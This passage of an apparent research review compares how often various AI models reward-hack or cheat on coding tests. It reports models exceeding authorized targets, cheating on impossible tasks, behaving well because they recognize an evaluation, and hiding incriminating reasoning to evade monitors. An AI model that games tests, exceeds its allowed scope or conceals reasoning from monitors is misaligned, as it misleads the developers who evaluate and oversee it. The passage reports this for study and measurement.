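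Some newer models are better at exploiting software but exploit their tests less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI reports that Astra's success rate on ExploitGym was 42.4%, up from 30.3% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks.

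Anthropic's models show a smaller improvement. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's own report, says that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged cheating, Mythos Preview cheated on 20% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%.

In other studies, training increased the tendency to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks and a version with additional reinforcement learning exploited 13.9%. The survey warns that such comparisons don't establish a general effect of model size. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on programming tasks led all four models tested to cheat. Telling them not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

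Cheating rates can vary as much between tasks and between companies as between generations of models. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents had to improve other AI models, and none cheated when the measure was a set of contest mathematics problems. On another set of tasks, a judge flagged most runs for cheating. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 exploits per run on the tasks where cheating occurred, while two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1.

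Task difficulty explains some of these contradictions. The stronger model that supplied Countdown-Code's examples cheated when it couldn't find an answer, Gui's models searched for leaks mostly on the hardest tasks, and many of the agents in the July incident had tasks that nobody could solve. A more capable model can solve more of the same tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat until developers give it harder ones. Removing faulty tasks, as the Qwen Team did, may therefore reduce tampering as well as measurement error.

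Low measured rates of misbehaviour can also result from flaws in the tests. Transformer, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra is unusually aware of being evaluated, so it might behave well because it recognizes the test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, argues that OpenAI had little time to correct such serious faults, since it released Astra less than two months after Sol, and that it probably trained the two models in similar ways. This evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI says that it changed both the training data and the grading. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct it to. A monitor that reads this reasoning could therefore detect less misbehaviour from Astra even if the two models misbehaved equally often.
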